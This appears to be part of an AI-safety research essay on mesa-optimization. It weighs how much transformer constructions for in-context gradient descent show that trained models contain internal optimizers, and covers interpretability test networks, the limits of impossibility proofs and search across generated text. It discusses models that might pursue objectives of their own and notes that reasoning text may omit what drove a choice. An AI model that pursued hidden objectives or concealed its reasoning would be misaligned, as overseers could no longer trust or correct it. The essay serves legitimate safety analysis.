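In a forum discussion of the paper by von Oswald and colleagues, one commenter argued that the result disposes of the objection that an internal optimizer would be too inefficient, or too much at odds with the biases of training, for a network to learn. The commenter added that the result leaves open whether training would favour optimizers that pursue consequences in the world over ones that only improve a prediction. This second claim seems right. The first is true of a few gradient steps on a regression problem, but training could still have trouble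 finding other kinds of optimizer.

### How much should a construction change one's mind?

Let $C$ be the claim that an architecture can express a certain optimizer, and $M$ the claim that training it in a certain way yields that optimizer. $M$ implies $C$, because training cannot produce weights that don't exist. For someone who learns that $C$ is true, the probability of $M$ therefore becomes

$$P(M\mid C)=\frac{P(M)}{P(C)} .$$

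The size of the change depends on how doubtful $C$ was before:

| $P(C)$ before | $P(M)$ before | $P(M)$ after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The first person's confidence hardly changes, while the second person's increases tenfold. They now have the same confidence because they already agreed that training would find the optimizer in one case out of ten if it existed. The construction resolves their disagreement about expressivity but gives them no reason to change that estimate.

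The same limit applies to the whole risk argument. If all six premises are needed, the conclusion also implies $C$, so proving $C$ can raise the conclusion's probability by a factor of at most $1/P(C)$.

In 2022 there was little reason to assign a low $P(C)$. Hubinger and colleagues had already cited recurrent networks that learned optimization algorithms. It was also well known that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. For a fixed number of examples, the prediction after one gradient step is a continuous function of the prompt, so some network can approximate it. A reader who knew this learned little from the mere fact that suitable weights exist.

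#### Why a short construction is better evidence

Proposition 1 gives more than bare existence, because it needs only one head and a few simple matrices. Suppose someone already accepts $C$ and gives $M$ a probability of 0.10. Suppose further that a short construction exists in 80% of the cases where training finds the optimizer, but in only 40% of the cases where the architecture can express it and training misses it. On learning that there is a short construction, this person should raise the probability of $M$ to

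$$\frac{0.10\cdot 0.8}{0.10\cdot 0.8+0.90\cdot 0.4}\approx 0.18 .$$

These percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect a difference of this kind. A computation that depends on few conditions tends to leave the other weights free, so more weight settings perform it. It has fewer parts that must work together before any of them helps. It leaves more of the network available for other tasks, so a limit on network size is less likely to exclude it.

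A construction has to be useful as well as short, though. The gradient-ascent version of Proposition 1 is just as short, but no sensible training procedure would favour it on regression problems. Researchers also look for elegant constructions and publish the ones they find, so a short construction is weaker evidence if, with patience, they could have found one for almost any simple algorithm.

### Possible and actual explanations

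Philosophers of science distinguish an explanation of how something could have happened from an explanation of how it did. *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (Pearson, 2018) traces "how-possibly" explanation to William Dray, who wrote in 1957 that its purpose is to "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened". Robert Brandon later described how-possibly and "how-actually" explanations as differing in how much evidence supports them. To explain how an organism actually acquired a trait by adaptation, a biologist ideally needs five kinds of evidence, including evidence that selection took place and that the trait is heritable. An account with only some of this explains how the trait could have arisen.

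By this standard, Proposition 1 is a how-possibly explanation of in-context learning. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes demonstrating that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A general approximation theorem does only the first, by guaranteeing that a suitable network exists. Proposition 1 is more informative because it identifies which matrix computes the errors and which applies the learning rate.

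The value of such an explanation depends on the audience. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (Persson, 2011) describes one variety, which shows that earlier beliefs did not rule something out after all. Someone who already saw nothing to rule it out, like the person in the table who started at $P(C)=0.9$, learns less from this.

The weights, predictions and responses to unfamiliar inputs of the small trained networks support a how-actually explanation of the way those networks solve regression problems. For a language model, the same experiments contribute only to a how-possibly explanation, because they show only that training on some data can produce the computation. This is compatible with *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (2018), which treats scientific models in general as evidence that can support a claim about either a possible or an actual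 explanation.

Pearson argues that a how-possibly explanation can be complete if the question is whether a general strategy of explanation is appropriate. Researchers who wondered whether it made sense to look for a learning algorithm in a transformer's activations got a fairly complete answer from the constructions. But determining whether a particular language model contains such an algorithm requires evidence from that model.

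### What are constructions good for?

A construction refutes any claim that the architecture cannot perform the computation. For example, Proposition 1 shows that a transformer can fit a model to its prompt even though its weights stay fixed, so we can't conclude from fixed weights alone that it is safe to ignore learning during use. The proposition does not rule out that trained transformers rarely do this.

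Constructions also put upper limits on the resources a computation needs. The construction for Newton's iteration, for example, would be a good reply to a developer who argued that a 60-layer network is too shallow to invert a matrix accurately. The computation may need far fewer resources than the construction uses, as was the case with the ridge regression construction of Akyürek and colleagues.

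Interpretability researchers can use a construction to predict properties of trained weights, such as the pattern of eigenvalues and ranks in Proposition 1, which rotation leaves unchanged. Most random weights lack this pattern, so finding it is informative. Its absence is evidence against that particular construction, but the network may still run the same algorithm in another way.

Hand-written networks are also useful for testing interpretability tools, because the researcher knows what they contain. In the running example, two different networks can both predict 2.1. One performs two gradient steps and corrects the example labels after the first step. The other is a two-layer associative memory that adds 0.35 to the regression weight in each layer, keeps its prediction in a separate coordinate and never changes the labels. A good tool should detect error correction in the first network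 but not in the second.

The researcher can check the tool's answer by restoring the original labels before the second layer, which changes only the gradient-descent network's prediction. Rotating the token vectors makes the test harder, because the zeros in the matrices no longer reveal the structure.

Such a test can show that a tool is unreliable, for example if the tool finds an optimizer in the memory network. But a tool that gets both networks right may still fail on a trained one, where the same neurons and heads can take part in many computations at once.

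### Could a proof of impossibility show that a network is safe?

A safety claim must cover all the weights that training might produce. A proof that no weights let a transformer run optimization in a forward pass would do this, and it would still hold after new data, further training or deliberate tampering with the weights. A construction can only refute such an impossibility claim. Failing to find a construction does not prove that none exists, since the right weights may be hard to think of.

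Hubinger and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that learns a separate output for every input, like a lookup table. Such a model can never be a mesa-optimizer, but it also can't generalise to inputs it hasn't encountered, so it lacks nearly everything that makes a network useful. They also conjecture, speculatively, that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Even if someone proved this, the result would apply only to systems whose training was sure to find the smallest or shallowest solution, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do that.

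The existing impossibility results for transformers are too narrow to support a safety claim. Merrill and Sabharwal's complexity bound concerns exact answers to problems of unlimited size, while a harmful optimizer might need only rough answers to moderately sized ones. The proof that one linear layer can do nothing with inputs and labels in separate tokens holds for all weights, but it stops applying once a preceding softmax layer copies each input and its label into the same token. A useful theorem would have to cover the whole deployed system, including any tools and memory. It would also need a mathematical definition of "optimizer" that includes every dangerous case, and the 2019 definition is too loose for that.

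### Searching within one pass or across many

The constructions concern a single forward pass, but a language model runs a new pass for each token and takes the earlier tokens as input. It can therefore search in text by listing several plans, comparing them over hundreds or thousands of passes, and choosing one.

The objection about loops does not apply to this kind of search, because every pass uses the same weights. Depth is also much less of a limit. At one gradient step per pass, as in the one-layer model of Huang and colleagues, the badly scaled regression problem would take about 690 passes and no additional layers. Hubinger and colleagues expected that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would favour mesa-optimization, since it gives a network more time to complete its computations. They were thinking of recurrent networks, but generated text can serve the same purpose.

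Asking a model that reasons at length to compare some plans is enough to show that it can search, without a weight construction. The objective of this search can also come from the prompt. A model that searches for the cheapest route will use the same weights to search for the fastest one when the request changes. Regression constructions don't help determine whether training has also given the model objectives of its own, which it pursues without a request.

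Developers can read the written part of a search, so it is easier to study than a search in the activations, although the text may leave out some of what determined the choice. Evidence that no single pass contains an optimizer would not show that the model is safe, because the model could still use its text to search for harmful plans. It could also do harm without any search, as the agent in the maze would if training had merely given it a habit of walking towards red things.
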